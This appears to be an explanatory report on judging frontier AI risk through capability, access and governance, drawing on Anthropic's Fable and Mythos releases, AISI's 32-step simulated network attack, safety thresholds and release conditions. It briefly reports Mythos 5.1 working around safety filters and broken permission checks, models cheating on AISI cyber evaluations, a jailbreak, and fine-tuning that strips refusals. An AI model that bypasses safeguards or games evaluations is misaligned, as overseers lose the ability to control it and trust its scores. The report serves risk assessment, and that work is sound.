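# Analysing frontier AI risk through model capability, access and governance together

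## Risk, release and the three factors

Frontier AI models are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of ability yet reached. They write software, help with scientific research and operate computers, and some of these skills would also help someone who wanted to build a weapon or break into a power grid. Companies, governments and independent researchers therefore try to judge how dangerous a given model is. Their judgement depends on what the model can do (capability), who can use it and on what terms (access), and who decides about it, checks it and can stop it (governance).

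### One model, two products

On 9 November 2026 the American AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model and cost the same. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Mythos has looser safeguards, and organisations that do security or biomedical work can apply for it through two verification programmes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, is a report of test results published with their release. It describes them as two configurations with "identical model weights". Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and they determine how it responds.

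Whether the two products carry the same risk depends on the danger in question. A thief who copied the weights would have the same file whichever product it had served, and could run it without Anthropic's filters. The products probably also share the model's unwanted tendencies. While its own staff were using Mythos 5.1, Anthropic caught the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks to finish a user's task. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored, but Fable's extra filters would not remove the tendency from the weights.

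Nobody can tell from the weights whether Mythos or Fable will do more harm through deliberate misuse. Mythos users meet fewer blocks, but Anthropic vets them. Anyone can use Fable, including people Anthropic would turn away from Mythos, but they have to get past its filters. To compare the two products, one would have to know how many ill-intentioned people try, how often the filters fail, and how good the vetting is.

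### The model and the system around it

What counts as a "frontier" model changes with each release. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's policy on severe risks, covers general models with "high-impact capabilities" whose abilities come near or exceed those of Google's other models. Mythos 5 was a frontier model in June 2026, and Mythos 5.2 is one now. Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next-most-capable model when Mythos 5 appeared, is a borderline case because whether it still counted depends on how close a model's abilities must be to those of the most capable models.

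A model is the trained weights. A system is the model together with whatever a developer builds around it, such as standing instructions, filters on questions and answers, tools and user accounts. Fable 5, the first of the Fable line, was a system because Opus 4.8 answered questions on certain topics in its place. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Claude Security, which uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a company's code for weaknesses and propose repairs for a person to review, is also a system. Refusal training is a borderline case. It changes the weights, so it belongs to the model, but Google lists it with account moderation and user verification as a deployment safeguard.

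How to interpret a test result depends on this distinction. Anthropic tests Mythos 5.1 to learn what the model can do, and Fable 5.1 to learn what the public will get. The same weights can also score differently in different setups. For example, Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better on Anthropic's website, where it runs with extra safety instructions, than it did without them.

### Capability, access, governance

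Capability means what a model can do with stated tools, software and computing budget. Finding vulnerabilities in source code is one example. Another is helping a person with a basic technical background to make a known chemical or biological weapon, and Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could give meaningful help with this. The definition includes tools, software and computing budget because other people will supply them. Google tries to test its models with the add-on software and extra computing that real users are likely to bring. What a model tends to do, rather than what it can do, is a borderline case. For example, Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more likely than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it cannot verify. The distinction between tendency and capability makes no practical difference to a user who gets a dangerous answer by lying.

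Access covers who can use a model, which parts they can use, what permissions they have and what checks apply. For example, anyone can use Fable 5.2, but a biomedical laboratory must apply to use Mythos 5.2. Claude Security is harder to classify. Anthropic limits direct access to Mythos 5.1 to vetted people and organisations, but every customer on its Enterprise plan can use Claude Security. Those customers receive the results of Mythos-level work on their code but cannot put questions to Mythos. Whether this counts as access depends on which of the model's abilities one is worried about.

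Governance means the rules, responsibilities and powers through which a developer, a state or another body decides on, checks and can halt AI development and use. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which commits the company to testing its models for catastrophic risks and publishing the findings, is governance by a developer. The US government's use of export controls against two of Anthropic's models in June 2026 was governance by a state. The research organisation METR, which tested Mythos 5.1 from outside, takes part in the checking because its findings inform Anthropic's launch decisions, but Anthropic makes those decisions.

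Capability, access and governance are three factors to examine in a model, and a single feature can involve all of them. A usage filter, for example, is part of the system and changes what the system will do. It also limits access by preventing some people from using the model in certain ways, and the developer may have added it because a rule required it. Anyone who classifies the filter under only one factor will miss what happens when the rule changes.

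Fable 5 went through several such changes in its first summer. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic had at first considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a model of this class and had let only a handful of organisations use it. Less than three months later, on 9 June, it released Fable 5 to the public. Access stopped on 12 June, following the government's export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive page for the system card. The model was back by 1 July. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that a new classifier (a program that sorts requests into permitted and blocked) stopped the technique behind the government's action in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only this one jailbreak (a trick for getting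 round safeguards). In August, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% because they had caught too many harmless questions, but it still barred work such as virology and toxicology.

A test of the model's weights alone could have produced the same score in June and August, even though what the public could get from the product changed repeatedly between those months.

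### From hazard to risk

Safety engineers distinguish a hazard, which is something that could cause harm, from risk, which is how likely and how severe the harm would be in a particular setting. Petrol is equally flammable in a sealed tank and on a garage floor, but the risk of fire is higher on the floor. A dangerous capability is a hazard. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other large developers. Its survey *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) states that such a capability does not guarantee harm in the setting where the developer plans to use the model. Google similarly distinguishes "inherent" risk, which a model would pose without safeguards, from "residual" risk, which remains once they are in place.

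To get from the hazard to the risk, an analyst needs a threat model, which is a stated causal path from an actor or a system to a specific harm. The Frontier Model Forum recommends building threat models in two ways. Analysts start with a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and work back to what an AI model might contribute. They also start with a capability and work forward to what somebody could do with it. The path has to be specific enough to test. "AI could help terrorists" is too vague, but "a person of low or moderate skill uses the model to make a known chemical weapon" can be tested, and it requires different tests from "a skilled team uses the model to design a new biological one".

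Uplift is the increase in an actor's reach or success that comes from using the AI. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the Mythos 5.2 system card on an exercise in which 16 participants worked on a problem about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another 16 on one about rare earths. Thirteen in the first group and 14 in the second said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model. These results suggest a great deal of uplift, although they are people's estimates of what would have happened without the model, and no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model saved time, but it is much less clear that it brought anyone closer to something that would work.

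Uplift also needs a baseline. For misuse, Google defines its thresholds by the added harm compared with a world without generative AI. When it decides whether to release a model, it also considers what other public models can already do. This second comparison gives the marginal risk, which is what a release adds to the risk that exists without it. Marginal risk suits a single decision but can mislead over a series of them. For example, every developer might release any model that raises an attacker's chance of success by less than one percentage point. Ten releases at 0.9 points each would take that chance from 1% to 10% without any developer breaking its rule. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". The alternative is to fix the baseline at one date, but then a careful developer may hold back a model whose equivalent is already on sale elsewhere.

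Expected harm combines threat models and uplift. It is the number of attempts times the chance that each succeeds times the harm per success, summed over all threat models. For Fable and Mythos, wide access mostly increases the number of attempts, and filters reduce the chance of success.

### Thresholds and safety frameworks

Developers seldom calculate expected harm before a release. They mostly rely on capability thresholds, which are the levels of dangerous capability at which a developer's own policy requires it to act. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could substitute for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 above CB-1 and below CB-2, but acknowledged some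 uncertainty about the CB-2 judgement.

The thresholds are part of a safety framework, a policy for testing models, comparing the results with the thresholds and adding safeguards when a model reaches one. In Google's version, staff run "early warning evaluations", tests built around particular threat models, before the first outside release of a new frontier model. They compare the results with an alert level, set a little below the real threshold so that the company has time to prepare. If the model has reached no threshold, Google treats the risk as acceptable. If it has reached one for misuse, the company adds safeguards such as filters, monitoring and user verification, tests those safeguards by attacking them, and protects the weights against theft. For the most serious thresholds, staff must also write a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the remaining risk is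 acceptable. An internal governance body then approves or refuses the release, and new incidents can reopen the decision later.

The Frontier Model Forum explains that this "if-then" design is appealing because a developer can commit in advance to measures against dangers that do not exist yet, without having to put them in place too early. The design works only if people can tell when the "if" condition has been met. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, but complains that the company has not made clear what result would have met that threshold. How well the frameworks work in practice depends as much on governance as on testing.

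### Four release conditions

A threshold describes the model. The safeguards that make sense above it depend on the release condition, the terms on which the model is available. There are four main ones, from the most open to the most closed:

- Open weights: anyone can download the parameters and run the model on their own machines. The developer cannot recall them, and users may be able to strip out whatever safeguards came with them.
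- Public service: anyone can use the model, but it runs under the developer's control, so the developer can filter requests, close accounts and change the safeguards later. Fable 5.2 is available on these terms.
- Vetted users only, also called trusted access: the developer first checks who the customers are and what they want the model for. Mythos 5.2 is an example.
- Internal use only: the developer's own staff use the model, and nobody outside can.

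The same weights can be under several of these conditions at once, as with Fable and Mythos. The list runs roughly from most to least dangerous for misuse by outsiders, and Google accordingly requires its review of misuse safeguards only for releases outside the company. But a model that acts against its developer's intentions can do so before any customer has seen it, so a model used only internally may pose a high risk of this kind even if the risk of outside misuse is very low. Google therefore also reviews "high-risk" internal uses, such as having a model automate AI research or build the company's own security infrastructure.

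Judging how dangerous a model is requires information about its capability, access and governance. For Fable 5.2, the test scores are the easiest part to obtain. An assessment would have to combine them with some idea of who is trying to misuse the model, how often the filters stop them, and whether anyone at Anthropic or in government would notice a failure in time to act.

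## Model capability, and why it does not settle the risk

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that, with a few exceptions, safety is not a property of a model the way a melting point is a property of a metal. They also argued that many people in AI assume something like the opposite. If that assumption were true, test scores would be enough, because a company could test a model once, before release, and know that it was safe wherever it was used.

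### The argument from missing context

Their argument is mainly about misuse, and it has three steps:

1. Whether an output is harmful usually depends on its context, meaning who wants it and what they will do with it.
2. Someone who intends harm can use the model without revealing that context.
3. The model therefore lacks the information it would need to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

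If this is right, better training cannot close the gap, because refusing all doubtful requests will turn away honest users, while granting them will help attackers.

The main example is phishing, in which an attacker sends an email that lures the recipient to a harmful web page or attachment. The email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to click a link, as many honest emails do. The harm is in the linked page, which the attacker doesn't need to show to the model that writes the email. To stop a model from writing phishing emails, a developer would have to stop it from writing emails at all, including for legitimate users such as marketing departments. Narayanan and Kapoor think email scanners and blocklists of web addresses are the best defence. They also distinguish this problem from jailbreaks, which a developer might one day fix, because an attacker can ask for a polite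 email about a deadline without breaking any safeguard.

Part of their biology example is out of date. In 2024 they wrote that information on creating pathogens was readily available on the internet, and that the hard parts were obtaining materials, growing cultures and spreading the result. Anthropic now places Mythos 5.1 above CB-1, its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, so the availability of information online is no longer enough to dismiss the concern. But they also argued that the only way to ensure a model didn't help a bioterrorist was to have it refuse bioengineering questions in general. Fable 5's original biology filters, which Anthropic has since loosened, came close to doing that.

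### The exceptions, and O'Keefe's reply

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some outputs are harmful however they are used, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material and word-for-word copies of copyrighted text. They think it makes sense to train models to refuse to produce these, and to study models when the concern is that people will rely on wrong legal or medical advice. They think their argument also applies to accidents, but less strongly.

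They originally listed sexual images made without the subject's consent as another exception, but withdrew it after a reader pointed out that a model cannot detect whether the person pictured agreed. They still think that refusing all nude images is a reasonable policy and that refusing all emails is not. The model lacks the relevant context in both cases, but honest users would lose more if it refused all emails. Model-level refusal can therefore be useful even when context is missing, and a developer may decide that for some subjects it justifies the loss to honest users. Anthropic made that choice when it kept Fable 5's blocks on virology and toxicology.

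Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, accepted many of their points but objected that their title was too sweeping. He thinks it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the system or the setting where people use it. Choosing between them takes care, and he finds blanket statements that exclude either unhelpful.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor say outright that they do not consider alignment training useless. Much of the remaining disagreement comes from treating two questions as one. The first is where to put a safeguard, and O'Keefe is right that the model is sometimes the best place. The second is whether anyone can tell from the model alone if it is safe to release. A developer can have good reasons to train refusals into a model and still be unable to answer the second question.

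### What an agent can see

The second step of the argument, that an attacker can hide the context, applied better to the chatbots of early 2024 than it does to agents. An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. If an attacker asks one agent to run an entire phishing campaign, the agent has to handle both the innocent-looking email and the harmful page, so it has the context that a request for the email alone would leave out.

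Models seem to make some use of it. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests in agentic settings more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also responds better in severe scenarios where the danger comes from the broader context rather than an explicitly harmful request. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as recent Claude models did, and still helped with legitimate security work. The developers ran these tests themselves, but the results are reason enough to treat the second step as weaker than it was.

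In many cases, a model's capability does not settle the risk because the same actions can be authorised or criminal. When a company hires a security firm to break into its network, the testers do much the same things as a criminal would. The testers have a contract, but it is not on the network, so an AI agent often cannot check whether a user who claims to have one is telling the truth. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) argues more generally that safety systems that look for context usually infer it from the content of the request, where an adversary can easily make it up. The paper proposes checking something harder to fake, such as the user's institution.

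An attacker can also divide the work so that one agent writes the email, another builds the page, and neither has the full context. This requires some effort and skill, so agents that take context into account probably do stop some people. They are most likely to stop people who need an agent to do everything for them.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

Researchers can measure how far an agent gets through a complete attack. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones" for this purpose. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first looking around to controlling the whole network. AISI estimates in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the attack would take a person 20 hours. The network has about 20 machines in four sections, and the model already has access when it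 starts. In the standard test, the model gets ten attempts, each using up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compiles results for successive models, some of them from Folkerts and colleagues' paper on the range. The table below combines these figures with later ones from AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI (2026) published the two bodies' joint test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

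| Model | Date | Average steps completed, of 32 | Full completions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 (with 10 million tokens) | 0 of 10 | Anterola and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 | Anterola and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 | Anterola and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 | Anterola and colleagues |
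| Mythos Preview, first version tested | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 | AISI |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | – | 6 of 10 | AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 | CAISI |

By August 2026, four publicly released closed models had finished the attack, according to CAISI, and the best two had succeeded in 6 and 7 of their ten attempts. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. Within two years, the best average had risen from fewer than two steps, by GPT-4o, to nearly the whole attack, although GPT-4o had only a tenth of the token budget used in the later tests.

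The two rows for Mythos Preview are for different checkpoints, versions of a model saved at different points in its training. AISI concludes that capability can jump without a new release, so a score applies to a checkpoint rather than a product name. Anterola and colleagues mix the two checkpoints when they list Mythos Preview with an average of 22 steps and 6 completions. The average is from the older checkpoint and the completions are from the newer one.

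Ten attempts are also very few. Anterola and colleagues point out that 2 successes in 10 are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. They also estimate that Opus 4.6 succeeds less than 5% of the time, but its ten failures are not enough to support that, because a model that succeeds 20% of the time will still fail all ten attempts about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). GPT-5.5 went from 2 completions in AISI's first report to 3 in its next. On its own, Mythos Preview's rise from 3 to 6 could also be luck, but the newer checkpoint was the first model to finish AISI's second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

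Anterola and colleagues propose that developers tighten their safeguards once a model finishes the attack at a rate distinguishable from zero. They require the lower end of the confidence interval to be above zero so that one lucky run does not trigger the rule. But with the interval they chose, a single success puts the lower end above zero, so one lucky run would trigger the rule, and Kimi K3's single completion would count. One success may still be a sensible threshold for a first alarm.

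The simulated network is also easier to attack than many real ones. It has no defenders or defensive software, setting off alarms carries no penalty, and the designers made sure there was a path through it. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has access to them. AISI cannot say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

### One model, many scores

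Even within cybersecurity, no single measure captures how capable a model is. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview on a range of short tasks that test separate hacking skills, while Mythos Preview did slightly better on a 32-step attack. Anthropic found Claude Opus 5 better than earlier Opus models at finding software vulnerabilities but far behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, gives the model 100% on individual tasks in simulated network attack but only 52% in evading detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular thinks GPT-6 Astra could pose meaningful risk to real systems, though the model had no success against fully hardened targets.

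The choice of test can change how far ahead a developer appears to be. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, with older closed models. GLM-5.2 performed like Opus 4.6, which was four months old, on short tasks, but like Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months old, on the simulated networks. GLM-5.2 stalled around step 11 of the 32, and AISI could not tell whether it lacked the skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. This matters to defenders because a human attacker could take over at a single hard step but would find it harder to make up for a model that can't sustain a long plan.

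Results also depend on how much computing the testers pay for. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. As a formula, with *B* for the budget and *a* and *b* for constants that differ between models and tasks:

success rate ≈ *a* + *b* × log₂(*B*)

AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, an average gain of between five and six percentage points each time the token budget doubles. A safety framework with a 20% threshold would allow the model after the first test but stop it after the second, even though its weights had not changed. In the same study, about 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

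Results on the 32-step attack are especially sensitive to the token budget. Anterola and colleagues, citing Folkerts and colleagues, report gains of up to 59% when the budget rises from 10 million tokens to 100 million, with no sign of levelling off. No model finished the attack on less than 30 million tokens, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have seen no completions and might have concluded that the models could not complete the attack. AISI therefore recommends that testers report a curve of scores against budget. If the curve is still rising at the end, the last score is a lower bound on what the model can do.

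Attackers can afford the larger token budgets. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and $1.19 with the weaker open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Some tests have become too easy to measure the best models. AISI tracks a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. It limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task because without the limit they succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. Even with the limit, AISI found that Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, which shows that its horizon is long but gives little indication of how long.

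Scores can be too high as well. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and a model that cheats may get credit for a skill it has not used. Scores can also be inflated by contamination, where the test questions were in the model's training data. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known vulnerabilities into working attacks, but OpenAI was concerned enough about contamination to build a new version from 20 newer vulnerabilities. These errors do not reliably cancel out, so testers have to look for each of them separately, by reading what the model did as well as its score.

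### Training compute as a threshold

Some lawmakers have used a simpler measure, the amount of computing used in training, counted in floating-point operations (single pieces of arithmetic, such as a multiplication). The EU's AI Act applies its "systemic risk" tier to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting requirement at 10²⁶. Narayanan and Kapoor complained that policymakers had no meaningful basis for choosing a figure and had settled on 10²⁶ "rather arbitrarily".

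Counting compute still has advantages. A developer knows roughly how much compute training will take before it starts, so a regulator can act before the model exists. The figure does not depend on how hard testers tried or whether the model cheated. It also covers dangers that nobody has thought to test for. Anthropic describes Opus 5 as a general-purpose model with no specific training for cyber tasks, yet its cyber capabilities exceed those of Opus 4.8. If dangerous skills arise as by-products of general improvement, a general measure may catch models that a list of specific tests would miss.

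Training compute, however, is a less direct measure of risk than a capability score. It excludes computing done after training, although results on the 32-step attack vary with the number of tokens the model uses then. It also does not distinguish between skills, so two models on the same side of a compute threshold may differ greatly in what they can do to a computer network. Developers learn to get more capability from the same amount of compute, so a fixed threshold corresponds to a different level of capability each year. Training compute is also the same for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share their weights, although Anthropic offers them on different terms.

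Most of these objections apply to using compute alone to decide whether a model is dangerous. They are much weaker if crossing a compute threshold only obliges a developer to run tests and report the results. A slightly misplaced threshold would then lead to some unnecessary testing or miss some models, and a regulator could move it as evidence comes in. Missing models is the more serious problem, so a compute threshold works better alongside some power to examine models below it.

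### Upstream and downstream safety

McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) explain in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that traditional safety engineering assesses a system in its context of use, which for a self-driving car includes the road layout, speed limits and weather. They call this downstream safety. Work on frontier AI usually addresses questions that are not tied to one application, such as whether a model could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb, and they call this upstream safety. The three-layer framework of Weidinger and colleagues similarly separates tests of a model's capability from studies of how people use it and of its wider effects.

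The 32-step attack is upstream evidence, because AISI chose the network to compare models and the test doesn't include any real company's defences. A hospital would need to answer the downstream question of whether someone with this model could get into its particular network, past its software and night-shift security staff, before anyone noticed. That depends on facts about the hospital that no AI developer can test in advance. The hospital could also reduce the danger without changing the model, for example by installing security updates sooner.

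The product people use lies somewhere between the two. CAISI and AISI switched off the system-level safeguards of the closed American models before testing them, to measure the most the models could do. OpenAI notes that GPT-6 Astra's published cyber results came from a special-access configuration called Daybreak Blue, not the default product. These are sound ways to measure capability, but the results are a poor guide to what an ordinary customer can get.

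Upstream work is also important in its own right, though, because some dangers do not start with a user. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument relies on a person who hides the context. A model could evade its developer's control without any such person, so its own tendencies are part of the danger. The setting still matters, since a model with no permissions can do less than one that runs the company's servers. But an upstream test of whether a model can and will evade controls is more direct evidence about that risk than a test of email-writing is about phishing.

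### What a capability test can establish

A capability test would be most useful if it showed that a model cannot carry out or assist an attack. Nobody could then use the model for that attack, whether they downloaded it, paid for it or stole it. Evidence of inability therefore puts an upper bound on the harm along one causal path under every release condition. In November 2024, AISI published a template for arguments of this kind, which developers can use in a safety case to show that a system lacks offensive cyber capabilities.

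Tests mostly yield lower bounds on capability. To conclude that a model cannot do something because it failed in tests, a developer also has to show that nobody else will get much more out of the model than its testers did. This has to hold for as long as the model is offered as a service the developer can withdraw, but for open weights it has to hold indefinitely, even as people retrain the model and computing gets cheaper every year. AISI acknowledges that its tests probably underestimate the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to draw out their best performance.

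The makers of the leading models can no longer argue that their models are unable to attack small and weakly defended networks. They may still be able to argue this for hardened targets, where Irregular saw GPT-6 Astra fail, but only while that result holds with better tools and larger budgets.

Capability tests can also give early warning. Narayanan and Kapoor recommended using red teaming, in which testers play the part of attackers, to find out what attackers will soon be able to do, so that defenders can prepare. They thought it pointless to ask whether someone could misuse a model, because the answer is always yes. They also wanted outsiders to lead red teaming, because a developer that builds the strongest possible attack may discover a danger it cannot fix and would then have to admit to releasing the model anyway.

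AISI's results from April 2026 were a warning of this sort, but defenders had little time to act on it. Axios reported that Anthropic, which announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, expected another company to need six to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber skills. GPT-5.5 finished the simulated attack within the month. Kimi K3, which Moonshot planned to release with open weights, came out 100 days after the Mythos announcement and finished the attack once in ten attempts. By average steps, however, Kimi K3 was closer to Opus 4.6, a model from February, so a defender's estimate of the time left would have depended on the measure used.

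The tests leave out most of the other terms in the expected-harm calculation. A model that completes the simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts does not have a 60% chance of success against a real company. The figure does not measure how many people will try, whether a filter or a suspended account will stop them first, or how much damage each success would do. It also leaves out marginal risk.

Kimi K3 shows how much these missing figures can matter. It averaged 17 steps, against 28.5 for the best American models. But CAISI and AISI had to switch off the American models' safeguards to get their result, while Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. A defender cannot judge from the scores alone whether to worry more about the stronger model behind working safeguards or the weaker one that anyone would soon be able to download.

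## Access: who can use a model, and on what terms

Anyone can download an open-weight model, but few people own a computer that can run one of the best. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) bases its analysis on the difference between release and access. Release is the decision to make part of an AI system available, such as its weights or its training data. Access is what people can do with that part in practice, which also depends on their money, hardware and skill. A university laboratory may be unable to afford the machines to run an open-weight model, while almost anybody, including criminals who know little about computers, can use a closed model through a simple chat window.

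### The 2023 gradient of release

In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest, and studied the risks with outside partners in the meantime. Until then, developers had mostly published their models in full. By 2023 they had tried many arrangements, and Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorted the releases of 2018 to 2022 into six levels:

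- Fully closed: nobody outside the developer can use any part of the system, and outsiders may not know that it exists. DeepMind's Gopher was closed, though DeepMind had announced it.
- Gradual or staged: the developer releases the system in steps and studies the risks between them, as OpenAI did with GPT-2.
- Hosted: people use the model through a simple interface on the developer's servers, as with the image generator Midjourney.
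- Cloud or API: other people's software can send requests to the model through an application programming interface (API). The developer can track users and limit how much they do. OpenAI first offered GPT-3 this way.
- Downloadable: anyone the developer allows can copy the weights, but the developer keeps back other parts, often the training data.
- Fully open: everything is available to everyone, including the training data, as with the BLOOM language model.

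More open releases make a system easier for outsiders to audit and study, but give the developer less control over misuse. Solaiman found that large companies moved towards more closed releases after GPT-2, especially for their more powerful models. Most of the fully open systems came from groups founded on a principle of openness.

The six levels do not form a neat gradient. A staged release is a schedule that can end at any level of access. Vetting is a separate choice, because a developer can restrict a hosted model, an API or a download to approved people. Solaiman thought vetting unreliable for downloads in particular, since an approved user can pass on the file. Users of a hosted model can share a password or a screen, but the developer can at least close the account. She still considered vetting worthwhile because it makes unapproved access somewhat harder.

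Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 would be at almost the same place on this gradient, since Anthropic hosts both and shares the weights of neither. An analyst needs to know more about what each user can do to describe how the two models differ.

### Three axes of access

In later work, Solaiman and her co-authors divide access into three axes. Resourcing is the money and hardware that people need to run a model or pay somebody else to run it. Technical usability covers the features that let people operate the model, such as a chat window, an API or the ability to fine-tune it (train it further on one's own examples). It also covers skill, licences and limits on a user's age or country. Utility is whether a given group of people can benefit from the model, which depends on the languages it handles, whether it accepts images, and how much text it can take in at once. Utility does not include how well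 the model performs in general.

The comparison covered the two open-weight and two closed models that scored highest on a Stanford University leaderboard in early 2025. All four are now far behind the frontier, and the prices are out of date.

| | Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | DeepSeek v3 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Open | Open | Closed | Closed |
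| Processors needed to run it oneself | 12 Nvidia H100s | 8 Nvidia H200s | Not possible | Not possible |
| Approximate cost of those processors | $300,000 | $256,000 | – | – |
| API price per million tokens, input / output | $5 / $16 | $0.27 / $1.10 | $10 / $30 | $3 / $15 |
| Users can fine-tune it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accepts images | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Longest input, in tokens | 128,000 | 128,000 | 128,000 | 200,000 |

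Open weights did not make a model cheap to use. Llama cost slightly more through an API than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The processors needed to run DeepSeek v3 cost as much as about 230 billion tokens of output from DeepSeek's own API. Few people would need that many tokens, so the main reasons to buy the hardware were privacy, control and a guarantee that nobody would change or withdraw the model. These reasons apply to legitimate users with sensitive data and also to criminals who want to hide their requests.

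The fine-tuning row matters for safety because fine-tuning can remove a model's trained refusals, even when the user does not intend it. Customers could fine-tune all four models, so closed weights alone did not prevent people from tampering with a model's behaviour, although a company that runs the fine-tuning on its own servers has a chance to notice the tampering.

Solaiman and colleagues list benefits and risks for each variable, and the two often have the same cause. For example, a good interface helps both doctors and attackers who cannot program. They don't say how much weight each variable should have, so an analyst can use the variables to describe access thoroughly but not to calculate a risk score. They are more definite about scale, saying that when more people can use a model, more people benefit, more may misuse it, and the developer has more activity to watch, in more languages.

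### How access widens

If only a few organisations can use a model today, many more will probably be able to use an equivalent one later, even if the developer never changes the terms of access.

Falling cost is one factor that widens access. Developers can compress a finished model by storing each weight with fewer digits. This reduced the price of the processors needed to run Llama 3.1 405B from about $300,000 to $200,000, with some possible loss of quality. Training a model to a given level of ability also gets cheaper. Solaiman and colleagues give DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2025, as an example of high performance at low cost. Cheaper training means that more organisations can build a model with a given dangerous skill, and some of them will publish the weights.

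Distillation can speed this up. A developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, so that the new model learns to imitate it. DeepSeek made small distilled versions of R1, some of which could run on a personal computer. Other companies can do the same with a rival's model if they can ask it enough questions. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, warns that America's adversaries can learn from the public models on which the Pentagon's systems rely, without having to break into those systems. A developer can close accounts that send suspicious numbers of requests, but it cannot keep a model's answers secret while selling them to the public.

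Stealing the weights would be quicker and more complete. As Just Security explains, an adversary that has the weights can modify the model for malicious purposes or study it to build a competitor. In a similar case in 2022, Stability AI began a staged release of Stable Diffusion, an early image generator, by hosting it, and somebody leaked the weights 12 days later.

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a developer has published the weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Computing hardware is an obvious candidate, since anyone with a copy of a very large model still needs machines to run it.

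### How far open-weight models are behind

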